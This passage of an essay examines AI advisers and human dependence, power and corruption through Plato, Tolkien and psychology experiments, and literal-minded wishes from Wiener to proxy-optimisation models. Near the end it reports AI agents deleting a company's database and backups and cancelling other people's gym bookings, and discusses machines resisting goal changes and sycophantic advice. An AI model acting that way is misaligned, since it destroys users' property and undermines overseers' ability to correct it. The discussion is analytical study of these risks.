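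These figures are rough. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so if Claude chose "moderate" and the person chose "mild", that counted as agreement. Because Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation separately, they couldn't tell whether someone who asked about showering used to decide such things alone. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence, the user had no working support from other people. Grief or illness may have damaged these users' judgement before they opened the app.

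Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.018 percent of conversations, or about one in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against her own values. Typically she had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then said it hadn't sounded like her. They found no such evidence for moral judgements. But this method mostly catches people who regret what they did and return to say so. The earring's wearers never regretted obeying it, so an adviser as good as the earring could take over someone's life without showing up in these figures.

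In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs up more often than average. The share of such conversations also grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't explain the growth, which might only mean that more vulnerable people had started leaving ratings. The high ratings are a problem either way, because companies use ratings like these to train their models.

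The hardest of the three questions to answer is whether people gradually lose the wish to decide, because that would take a study that followed the same users for years. The limited evidence suggests that most people still have the wish. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose AI advisers, cites earlier work in which people were reluctant to let machines make moral decisions that affect others. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026), people rarely adopted moral advice from an AI when it came with bad reasons, which suggests they were still using their own judgement.

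Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) describe that experiment in *Tailored to you* and ran a longer one themselves, recruiting 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. How close participants felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. Seeking advice from AI could also affect how willing people said they were to seek it from other humans. However, the trial was short, and every group talked to an AI, so there was no comparison with people who had a human adviser or none.

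### The user, the assistant and the human alternative

The substitution test can start with a comparison of people who used the same assistant in different ways. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, four engineers who handed all the coding to the AI averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent, about the same as the group without AI. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment. People who had asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone, compared with 76 percent for people who had asked for hints.

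These people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the way they used it may not explain their results. Liu's participants who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the group that never had one. Ignoring an assistant doesn't teach people fractions, so those who ignored it were probably more capable or more determined to begin with, even though the two groups had similar scores on the easy first test. The same may be true of people who ask for hints.

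Changing the assistant gives firmer evidence, because researchers can randomly assign people to different versions. In a trial that Fan describes, Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Those whose GPT-4 tutor was instructed to give hints instead of solutions did 127 percent better in practice and had no detectable disadvantage in the exam. This suggests that much of the harm came from the tutor's design, although some disadvantage may have gone undetected. The students mattered too, since any of them could presumably have asked the plain tutor for a hint, so a change in either the tutor or the students might have prevented the harm, as with the drunk driver.

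The other substitution replaces the assistant with a human adviser. Shen and Tamkin's trial had no such group, and Anthropic lists the comparison as an open question. A colleague who wrote all the code on request would probably leave a learner just as ignorant. A printed answer key might have the same effect, because Liu and colleagues had given their AI the solution to every problem in advance, and a participant only had to type "answer?" to see it.

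But few colleagues would put up with this for long. Liu and colleagues describe a mentor who notices that a student keeps bringing him new problems without learning, and sits him down to talk about it. Current assistants rarely refuse to help for that reason. Human advisers also seem to flatter people less. Cheng and colleagues (2026), whose work Akbulut and colleagues summarise, found that several language models gave more sycophantic advice than ordinary people did. For example, a friend who is tired of hearing complaints about a boyfriend may be a worse listener than Claude, but she is more likely to say that he has a point.

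### People have always delegated

The strongest reply to all this is that people have always relied on others. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this reply. For example, they don't count someone as disempowered if she forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. She can still go where she wants, and probably more easily than before. In this report's terms, she has lost a skill but gained personal power, at least as long as GPS works. They also note that children defer to their parents and patients to their doctors, often appropriately.

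The reply works well for skills but is less convincing for judgement, because people need judgement to choose whom to rely on and to notice when they have chosen badly. A patient can get a second opinion before letting a surgeon operate, and the surgeon has had years of training in what she owes him. Someone who asks one assistant about her health, her marriage and her breakfast, and trusts nobody else, has no second opinion to compare with its advice. But people could depend on a parent or a guru in the same way long before there were chatbots. AI has made such an adviser cheap and available at any hour.

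Some uses of AI also make people more capable. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains went mainly to people who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with the colonoscopy software later did better examinations, though the study covered only six doctors and relied on existing records.

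The most encouraging result comes from a trial of 968 people by Kumar and colleagues (2026), which Fan also describes. Participants practised responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by nearly a full standard deviation on most measures. Unlike the people who sent Claude's messages to their partners, they had to come up with their own words.

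## Rings of power, and experiments on people given power

The earring and the AI assistants mainly affect their users, but people who fear powerful tools more often fear that the holder will hurt someone else. Plato told a story about this danger, in which a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible. Psychologists have since studied a similar question in experiments that give some people power over others and observe how they use it.

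### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, the story is told by Glaucon, who argues for injustice only because he wants to hear Socrates refute the best case for it. Glaucon says justice began as an agreement. People would like to wrong others, but they hate being wronged more than they would enjoy doing it. Most of them can't wrong others and avoid being wronged themselves, so they agree to forbid both. On this account, people accept justice as a compromise because they are too weak to get what they really want.

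Gyges is a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia. An earthquake opens the ground where his flock is feeding, and he climbs down and finds a hollow bronze horse containing a corpse that wears a gold ring. He takes the ring, and when he turns its setting towards his palm, he becomes invisible. He arranges to become one of the messengers to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne.

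Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man, and predicts that both men would soon be stealing and killing as they pleased. He concludes that if the just man behaves like the unjust one once the ring removes the risk of punishment, then fear had kept him just.

Glaucon has no evidence for the prediction his argument rests on. Even if the prediction is right, his conclusion is too strong. A man who steals from the royal treasury once he is invisible may still have paid for his bread because he liked the baker, rather than out of fear.

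Glaucon thinks the ring only releases a greed that everyone already has. If so, the substitution test can't show whether the fault lies in the ring or in people. Taking away the ring would remove the harm and replacing Gyges with a better man wouldn't, which seems to put the fault in the ring. But any replacement would have the same greed as Gyges, so the swap would fail even if the fault lay in people.

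The danger Glaucon describes comes from impunity, and a magical tool is only one way to get it. Invisibility gives Gyges personal power, which he uses to get power over others. Once he is king and nobody dares to punish him, he could throw the ring away and carry on openly.

In his answer, which takes up much of the rest of the dialogue, Socrates argues that a person is just when reason governs anger and appetite. Someone who takes whatever he can get feeds his appetites until they govern him. As Katz (2003) summarizes it in *The Rings of Tolkien and Plato*, such a man ends up anguished and friendless, and no amount of power makes up for that.

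Socrates' claim that the ring would harm its user doesn't contradict Glaucon's prediction about how people would use it. Perhaps most people would take the ring and it would ruin them. Socrates' reply also depends on a claim about happiness that is hard to check, since some tyrants seem to have been untroubled by what they did.

### Tolkien's Ring

J. R. R. Tolkien's One Ring also makes its wearer invisible. In *The Hobbit*, Bilbo Baggins finds it and learns little else about it. In *The Lord of the Rings*, his heir Frodo has to destroy the Ring, which the dark lord Sauron made to rule the world. As Katz points out, both rings let a person satisfy desires without regard for anyone else, but Tolkien's also corrupts whoever uses it. Socrates has to argue that injustice would slowly ruin Gyges, whereas Tolkien shows such ruin happening and makes the Ring partly responsible.

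Gyges's ring doesn't influence what he does, so it fits the neutrality thesis. The One Ring doesn't fit, because Sauron put much of his own power into it and it works to get back to him. A kind wearer can't make it safe. Frodo warns Gollum, who has sworn an oath on the Ring, that it is already twisting him.

Even so, the Ring affects people very differently. Gollum, then called Sméagol, killed his friend Déagol to get it. He kept it for nearly five hundred years, and by the time Frodo meets him he has two personalities, which agree on little except that Sauron mustn't have it. Bilbo spared Gollum's life on the day he found the Ring. He kept it for sixty years and then gave it up, though he needed some pushing.

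Boromir, a brave soldier, wants to use the Ring to defend his city and tries to take it from Frodo by force. Katz thinks he fits Glaucon's argument best, because he is a virtuous man corrupted by the temptation of power. But Glaucon's just man does wrong because nobody can catch him. Boromir doesn't expect to escape notice, and he attacks Frodo because he believes he would use the Ring well.

The elf queen Galadriel turns the Ring down when Frodo offers it to her because she foresees that she would become as terrible as Sauron. Frodo's gardener, Sam, carries it briefly when he believes Frodo is dead. He imagines commanding armies and turning Sauron's wasteland into a garden, decides that one small garden is enough for him, and later hands the Ring back. Katz argues that Galadriel and Sam both refuse the Ring because they know who they are and what they can do.

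Katz also says that everyone can reject a ring of power. That may be true of someone deciding whether to pick it up, but it isn't true of Frodo at the end. He has had the Ring for years and carried it for months under terrible strain, and at the edge of the fire he claims it. Tolkien (1963), in *Letter to Eileen Elgar, September 1963*, denied that this was a moral failure, comparing the way Frodo's mind broke to the way his body might have been crushed by a falling rock. Galadriel never held the Ring and Sam held it only briefly, so their refusals don't show that they would have done better in Frodo's place.

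Tolkien (1951) explained what the Ring stands for in *Letter to Milton Waldman, publisher, 1951*. He wrote that people want power in order to make "the will more quickly effective", and that this desire leads to "the Machine (or Magic)". He used "the Machine" to mean any use of external devices in place of developing one's own talents. That resembles kazinator's complaint about the earring, which did the wearer's thinking for her. But Tolkien also included using one's own talents to dominate, which he described as "bulldozing the real world, or coercing other wills". An orator who uses only his voice to talk a crowd into attacking its neighbours is using the Machine in this sense.

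Tolkien therefore wouldn't have blamed only technology or only personal power. He distrusted devices as shortcuts, and he distrusted domination with or without a device. According to a post on The Hall of Fire, a Tolkien forum, he wrote in another letter that the story was about power exerted for domination, and that nuclear physics could serve that purpose but didn't have to.

### What power might do to a person

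The historian Lord Acton wrote in the nineteenth century that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". If he was right, power changes people for the worse, but it may instead reveal what they were already like. Critics of Tolkien divide in a similar way. According to *Addiction to power in The Lord of the Rings*, Katz thinks the Ring reveals each character's morality, while Patricia Spacks sees evil gradually destroying even characters who start out mainly virtuous. A third possibility is that power makes no difference on average.

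An experiment can help separate these possibilities by giving power to some people at random. If power changes people for the worse, those who get it should behave worse than those who don't, whatever they were like before. If power reveals what people are already like, selfish people should behave worse with it, and decent people should behave as well as before or better. Average behavior might then hardly change, because the two effects cancel out, but people living under a selfish governor would still be worse off.

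*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) presents the best-known theory of how power affects the mind. It defines power as the capacity to affect other people by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. According to the theory, powerful people enjoy more rewards and freedom, so they feel better, pay more attention to rewards, think more automatically and act with less inhibition. People without power face more threats and punishments, so they watch for danger, attend to what others want and hold themselves back.

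Lower inhibition could support either view. A cautious man who starts shouting at his staff after a promotion may have changed, or he may have wanted to shout for years. Galinsky et al. (2003), in *From power to action*, expected power to have "metamorphic effects" on whoever experiences it. The review *Interpersonal Power* (2013) agrees that power can profoundly change people, but adds that it also frees them to express themselves, so whether the outcome is good or bad may depend on their traits.

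### Leaders with other people's money

Many early experiments only asked people to remember or imagine having power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave students real control over other students' pay. In their first experiment, they randomly picked 162 of 478 participants at a Swiss business school to be leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about followers sitting in the same room.

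By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more at a cost to the follower of 60. Some leaders had a further option, to take 150 more at a cost of 180. Others had three followers, who shared the loss. Whenever leaders took more, their followers lost 6 points for every 5 that the leader gained, so the group ended up poorer. This is how often leaders were likely to make one of these selfish choices, according to the statistical model that Bendahan and colleagues fitted:

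| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Random selection makes it hard to argue that the more powerful leaders were worse people to begin with. But the leaders' situations differed in more than power. When a leader took 50 points from three followers, each lost 20 instead of 60, so no follower lost much. And a leader with the fourth option could gain three times as much by being selfish.

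Bendahan and colleagues explain the leaders' choices with a simple model. Suppose a leader starts with L and takes an amount x, each unit of which is worth l. Taking more than the amount n that other people consider fair causes some discomfort. With c for the discomfort per unit and p for the leader's power, the leader's satisfaction is

U(x) = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

The leader takes more than the rule's limit, n, only if l is larger than c(p), the discomfort of breaking the rule. The model assumes that c falls as power rises, so breaking the rule bothers a powerful leader less. A bigger prize alone wouldn't tempt anyone to break it, because the discomfort grows in proportion to the amount taken.

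That assumption is doubtful. Part of the discomfort probably comes from breaking the rule at all, and that part may be about the same for a small theft as for a large one. A man who wouldn't cheat for one franc might then cheat for three, even though he minds cheating just as much. If so, the extra option tempted leaders without changing them.

The second experiment followed leaders over fifteen rounds. First, all the participants said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent chose the selfish option, and everyone saw the result. Bendahan and colleagues then appointed 168 leaders, each with one follower and three options. After five rounds they gave 72 of them two more followers, and after ten rounds they gave the same 72 an extra option to take 150 points (about three dollars).

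Among the leaders who had not endorsed the selfish choice beforehand, 44 of the 94 with low power never made it in the last ten rounds, compared with 13 of the 67 with high power. The estimated probability that a high-power leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 percent to 25 percent with the additional followers, an increase that could be due to chance. Most of the rise came with the additional option, which offered a larger prize and brought the probability to 39 percent. For low-power leaders, it stayed at about 14 percent throughout.

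The experiment also comes fairly close to Glaucon's test. The leaders were all anonymous and their followers couldn't punish them, so in effect they all wore the ring. In both groups, at least half of the leaders went against what they had said a responsible leader should do. Glaucon predicted that nobody would hold out, but 57 leaders did, though they gave up only a few dollars, far less than the kingdom Gyges was offered.

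The leaders' characters made less difference than they would if power revealed what people are already like. Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at the start, but honesty didn't detectably protect them once they had more power. Testosterone did seem to matter, since power had more than twice as large an effect on leaders with high levels as on those with low levels. Mead et al. (2018) later asked whether power makes people with high testosterone more narcissistic. Only 72 leaders in the original experiment had high power, a small sample for finding out what kind of person power affects most.

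Another experiment suggests that power can affect how leaders reason as well as what they can take. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) used a similar game and found that leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way about moral issues. The chance to take more doesn't explain this so easily, although the leaders might have been making excuses for what they already meant to do.

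### People who care about being moral

In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) found better evidence that power reveals what people are already like. They studied moral identity, roughly how important being moral is to someone's sense of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, when people felt powerful, those with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly and those with a strong one acted less selfishly.

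We would expect this if power lets people do what they already wanted. That idea would fit Gollum and Galadriel in Tolkien's story, but it is harder to reconcile with the Swiss games, in which honest leaders got worse too. One possible explanation is that someone can be honest by habit, whereas a person with a strong moral identity may ask what a good person would do in a new situation. The kind of power also differed. DeCelles and colleagues studied the experience of feeling powerful, while the Swiss leaders could take a tempting amount of other people's money, so a manager who behaves well when she feels powerful might still take the money.

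### Findings that failed to replicate

Some of the best-known results about power have not held up. One came from a 2006 experiment in which Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to recall having power and others to recall being powerless, then asked them all to draw a letter E on their foreheads. Those who recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. The result suggested that powerful people forget how things look to others.

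Many Labs 3, a 2016 project in which many laboratories repeated the same studies, found no evidence of that effect, and FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* records the replication as a failure. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried again with students in person and with British and American participants online. Their overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.33, which is wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction.

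The evidence for power posing is also weak. In a study of 42 people, Amy Cuddy and her colleagues reported that standing in an expansive posture changed people's hormones and made them more willing to take risks. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that Eva Ranehill's team repeated the study with 200 people. Those in expansive poses said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and bets were no different from those of people in submissive poses. Cuddy's group responded with a list of 33 published studies that supported power posing. Such a list is weaker support than it looks, because journals have tended to leave out negative results.

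Lammers et al. offer an explanation for why some studies that ask people to remember having power find no effect. They found that recalling power has more effect on people who can easily think of an example, so a study might find nothing if its participants struggle to remember one. That may be right, and if so, such studies are an unreliable way to learn about people who have power now and don't need to remember it.

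Some psychologists distinguish social power, which is power over others, from personal power, which is independence from other people's influence. They reported that recalling the two kinds led people to stereotype others to different degrees. Whether their findings replicate is disputed. In *Social and Personal Power* they argue that a later replication largely supports them, but concede that its results on stereotyping were weaker. This is very little evidence from which to conclude that being good at getting what one wants makes a person worse. The money games don't help, because every leader in them had power over someone else.

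### Generosity with and without an audience

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, is a better guide than any one experiment. In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers with a total of 14,871 participants. They found no significant average effect of temporary power on helping, giving and cooperating. The result was much the same whether the experiments gave people an actual role or asked them to recall having power.

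But the effect depended heavily on whether anyone was watching. When others could see their behaviour, powerful people were more generous than people without power by 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could see it, they were less generous by 0.37, although the confidence interval just includes zero. They were also more generous than those without power when a request stressed what they would gain by helping, but not when it stressed the benefit to others.

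This result suggests that powerful people care about their reputations at least as much as about the people they help, and that they would behave differently with Glaucon's ring. But only 10 of the 106 results came from visible behaviour, and four of the five largest of these need checking. Two come from unpublished experiments with exactly the same group sizes and proportions of women as the other two, which were published, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted the same experiments twice. The remaining six results still point in the same direction. The appendix also lists several negative effects with entirely positive confidence intervals. These may be printing errors, but they make the averages hard to verify.

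The evidence on wrongdoing is less reassuring than the evidence on generosity. In a meta-analysis of 132 samples in the *Journal of Business and Psychology*, Zhang and Wei (2023) found that people with more power behaved more unethically, while people with more status, meaning the respect of others, behaved less unethically. A retired judge, for example, may have high status but little power. Status may discourage wrongdoing because people who depend on respect have more to lose from a scandal.

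Yet *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports nearly the opposite pattern for generosity. Among 150 people who divided money anonymously, those who felt more powerful gave more away and those who felt they had more status gave less. The researchers didn't assign these feelings, so generous people may simply feel more powerful. Still, the result contrasts with the experiments that Zhu and colleagues combined, in which powerful people tended to be less generous when nobody could see what they gave.

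Wealth can also give people power over others, and the evidence on its effects has shifted too. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which people of higher standing behaved less ethically. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that, across many studies, people of higher social class are slightly more likely to help and cooperate. This counts against the idea that any advantage makes people selfish, but it doesn't refute Acton, because class is only loosely related to power over others.

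Together, these studies give little support to the idea that power reliably makes people less kind. They give somewhat better support to the claim that people with power take more when the prize is large and nobody can stop them. The Swiss games are the best evidence for that claim, but they don't show how much of the effect came from a change in the leaders and how much from a better offer.

### From students to rulers

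We can't conclude from results with three dollars at stake that rulers in control of a treasury must be far worse than students. Larger stakes would tempt a ruler more, but the victims would also lose more, and someone who takes a dollar from a classmate might be horrified at the thought of starving a province.

The experiments are also much shorter than the stories. Low-power leaders in the Swiss game didn't behave worse over fifteen rounds, so having a little power for about an hour seems to do nothing. High-power leaders did behave worse over time, but they also got more power at each stage, so we can't infer from the game what twenty years of great power would do to someone. That person would have time to get used to luxury and would be surrounded by people with reasons to flatter him. Frodo and Gollum deteriorate slowly, and no experiment with students has tested that kind of decline.

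Rulers also differ from students in how they got their power. Bendahan and colleagues chose leaders at random because corrupt people may seek power, in which case corrupt rulers wouldn't prove that power had corrupted them. Random selection makes the experiment fairer, but it also means that nobody in the Swiss study had to betray a friend or campaign for ten years to become a leader, as a politician might. If ruthless people are more likely to seek office and better at getting it, rulers could be much worse than average even if power changed nobody. But elections might screen out some of the worst candidates, so the direction of the bias isn't certain.

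The best safeguard against misuse of power by a general with an army or an executive with an obedient AI system depends on which explanation is right. If bad people seek power, it would help to choose holders who don't want it. Plato suggested in a later book of *The Republic* that the best-governed city is the one whose rulers are least eager to rule. Tolkien's heroes do something similar when they let a hobbit carry the Ring. In his letter to Waldman, Tolkien described hobbits as unusually free from ambition and greed. If power changes whoever has it, a reluctant holder is only safer for a while, and it would be better to limit how much anyone can take and how long they can stay in a position to take it.

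## Wishes granted literally, and what a parable can prove

A ruler who never wanted power and means well can still do great harm if his servants carry out a badly worded order to the letter. Many stories about magic wishes put someone in his position. The wisher asks for something ordinary, such as money or less housework, and gets it, but things go wrong for reasons that differ from story to story.

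### A broom, a monkey's paw and a fish

In Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), a boy uses a spell to make a broom fetch water while his master is out. He has forgotten the words that stop it, and the water spreads through the house. He splits the broom in two, but both halves get up and keep fetching water. Then the master comes home and sends the brooms back to their corner with a few words.

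The master could have used the same broom safely, so the substitution test places the danger in the boy. But he means no harm and lacks only the few words that would stop the broom. A broom that stopped by itself when the tub was full would have been safe even with him.

In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a soldier brings a dried paw back from India. It grants three wishes to each of three owners, and the first owner used his last wish to ask for death. The soldier's friend wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, machinery kills the friend's son at the factory where he works, and the company, without admitting responsibility, offers the parents £200. They wish him back, hear a knock at the door, and use the last wish to send away whatever is outside.

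In "The Monkey's Paw", the fault is in the tool. A different owner would probably have done no better, since the paw brought misery to the first two as well, but the son would have lived if his father had borrowed the £200 from a bank.

In the Brothers Grimm's tale "The Fisherman and His Wife", a fisherman catches an enchanted fish and lets it go, and his wife sends him back to ask it for a cottage in place of their hovel. Soon she wants a castle, and then to be king, emperor and pope. The fish grants each wish, but when she finally asks to be like God, she finds herself back in the hovel. Better wording wouldn't have helped her, because the fish understood what she meant every time. Her husband would have been content with the cottage, so the fault lies in what she wanted.

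### Wiener's machines

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, thought engineers could learn from the stories of the broom and the paw. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people might eventually understand a machine, but not in time to change what it was doing. He was answering the belief, common in his day, that a machine could produce only what people had put into it and that they could therefore always step in. He pointed to programs that learned to play checkers from their own games and, after 10 to 20 hours, could beat the people who had written them.

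Wiener argued that control takes information as well as strength. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles, but he can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. The apprentice might have found the right spell in his master's library, but he could have drowned while looking for it. Wiener's example from industry was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Its owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

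Six months isn't fast by most standards, but the danger depends on how quickly the damage grows compared with how quickly the owner discovers it. Wiener wrote that if we can't step in once the machine has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener explained why people usually get by without such certainty. They compare each step with what they had hoped for, and turn back if they don't like it. They can't do this with a machine they can't inspect until it has finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over. He worried most about machines that might decide when to launch nuclear weapons. If a programmer sets such a machine to win a war game and forgets to specify that his own side must survive, it may win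 with a plan that kills everyone on both sides.

People have always made careless wishes, but they used to lack the means to carry them out fully. As Wiener put it, "human impotence has hitherto shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly". The machine's amplification is unusual because it enlarges the effect of what its holder forgot as well as what he wants.

Wiener also blamed some of the people who use machines. The "gadget worshiper," as he called him, likes a machine because it never talks back, and perhaps also because he can hold it responsible for a terrible decision. Armies do something similar when they give a firing squad a few blank cartridges. Someone who buys a machine to shift blame isn't an innocent wisher, and giving clearer instructions won't make him less dangerous.

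Wiener's use of "The Monkey's Paw" is less convincing. He took the story to show that magic gives "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". But a talisman that only took wishes literally could have produced £200 in many ways, such as banknotes found in an old coat, and few of them would involve a death. The writer Samuel Arbesman recalls that the paw's maker wanted to show that people who interfere with fate "did so to their sorrow". So the paw is more like a booby trap than a machine that follows instructions too exactly. The bottle factory supports Wiener's argument much better, because nobody designed it to ruin its owner.

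### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a device with neither malice nor a mind. The Outcome Pump contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so its user sees only futures in which it did. The user can also make a reset more likely for some outcomes than for others. If the chance of a reset is 99 percent for heads and 1 percent for tails, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times in 100.

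The user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is inside. The pump doesn't understand English, so he shows it her photograph and sets it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump has a button for users who regret a wish, and it almost always resets futures in which someone presses that button. A burning beam falls on the man before he can reach the button.

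If he forbade explosions, she might fall from a window and break her neck, and if he forbade that too, something else would go wrong. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

That depends on how strongly the pump selects for distance. Suppose that without the pump there is a 1 in 10 chance that firefighters carry the mother 50 metres away, and a 1 in a million chance that an explosion throws her 150 metres. Rescue is then 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. If the man sets the pump to reset every future in which she ends up less than 50 metres away and keep the rest, that ratio doesn't change.

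He might instead set the pump so that the chance of keeping a future is proportional to her distance. That triples the odds of an explosion relative to rescue, but rescue is still far more likely. If the chance of keeping a future grows tenfold with every ten metres, those odds rise by a factor of ten billion, making an explosion 100,000 times as likely as rescue. The man's wish is crude in every case, but it is deadly only when the pump strongly favours extra distance. Yudkowsky allows for something like this, because he doesn't count a genie as dangerous if it isn't very powerful or intelligent.

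### A goal that leaves something out

The same thing can happen without magic. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine whose designer cares about several things but gives it a goal, called a proxy, that covers only some of them.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community. Each has a score, and the system's value to the designers is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so in the model the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the machine to maximise revenue plus quality.

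Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each. If the machine treats the two scores in each pair alike, this is what happens as it pushes harder:

| | Revenue and quality (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | Proxy | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Moderate push | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Strong push | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
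| Maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the machine does what its designers hoped, and the value rises from 16 to 20, the highest total the limit allows. Raising the proxy from 10 to 14 then brings the value back down to 16. The last 1 percent of improvement in the proxy lowers the value by almost 2 more points.

The turn happens because the limit applies to the squares of the scores. Raising a score from 1 to 2 uses up 3 units of the limit, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses up 13. Early on, the machine can gain a lot of revenue by giving up a little variety, but by the end it gives up a lot of variety for hardly any revenue. It keeps going because its goal doesn't include variety.

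The designers mean well. Replacing them with others who could measure only two of the four things wouldn't help, because every pair leads to the same 14.14. If the designers could measure all four, the same machine would take them to 20 and keep them there. A machine too weak to push past the second row would also have left them better off. So changing either the designers' knowledge or the machine's strength prevents the loss.

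Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that, under certain conditions, a machine that keeps improving any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually make its designer worse off, with no limit on how much. They assume that the designer always prefers more of each thing they value, that these things compete for limited resources, and that the machine eventually pushes the proxy as far as it will go. At least one thing the proxy leaves out must also be able to get very bad. Finally, changing the world ever further in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. In mathematical terms, for any given amount, the possible states worth at least that much to the designer form a closed and bounded set.

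That last condition matters a great deal. The scores in the example stop at zero, so the designers end up less than 2 points below where they started. If they had left out only one of the four things, the machine would have given them about 5.8 for each of the other three, for a total of 17.3, which is worse than 20 but better than the 16 they began with. An incomplete goal may therefore do little damage if the forgotten thing can't get much worse, as with variety in content, which can't fall below zero. The damage can be much greater when the forgotten thing is a son's life, as it was for the father who wished for £200.

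Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss two remedies. The first is to stop the machine from changing anything its goal leaves out. This is safe but useless in the example, because keeping variety and well-being at 7 leaves no room to increase the proxy. The second is to let people check the results at regular intervals, then change the goal or switch the machine off. They show that this can work if the machine doesn't waste resources, interfere with people's ability to change its goal, or change the world faster than people can react. Wiener also worried that machines would act too fast for people to react.

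But the second remedy depends on people being able to see how everything they care about is going. The designers in the example left well-being out because they couldn't easily measure it, so they might not notice when to stop.

### Machines that understand what people mean

Unlike the pump, which understands nothing, current language models usually grasp what people mean. If someone tells a model that his mother is in a burning building, the reply will almost certainly advise him to call the fire brigade. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, even the single word "answer?" was enough to convey what was meant, and a device that followed only the literal words couldn't have done much with it.

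*Value Is Complex and Fragile*, an online essay from 2012, presented the pump as a good picture of advanced AI and argued that a mind that hadn't evolved with ours wouldn't know what not to do. Anyone who wanted a cake would have to tell it not to use squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas. This now looks wrong about language models, which learn from human writing and suggest ordinary ingredients like flour when asked how to make a cake.

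In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky denied that his essay had made this mistake. He said he had been writing about how complicated human values are, and so about how much an AI would have to want, rather than about what it could understand. The distinction is real, since a burglar can know that a householder wants to keep her silver without caring whether she does.

In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier conclude that AI can't yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. They mention one AI agent that deleted a company's database and all its backups while trying to get past a snag, and another that got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

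These incidents don't settle the matter, because the agents might have failed to understand, or might have understood and carried on anyway. A current model would surely answer yes if asked whether a company would mind losing its backups. If the agent could have given the same answer, it had the knowledge and didn't act on it. A few incidents also don't show how often agents go wrong, so models may still usually do what people mean.

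Raghavan and Schneier have proposed a measure, the genie coefficient, of how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. Their essay doesn't report any measurements. Measurements would be useful, although a single number wouldn't distinguish an agent that misunderstands what the person meant from one that understands it and acts against it anyway.

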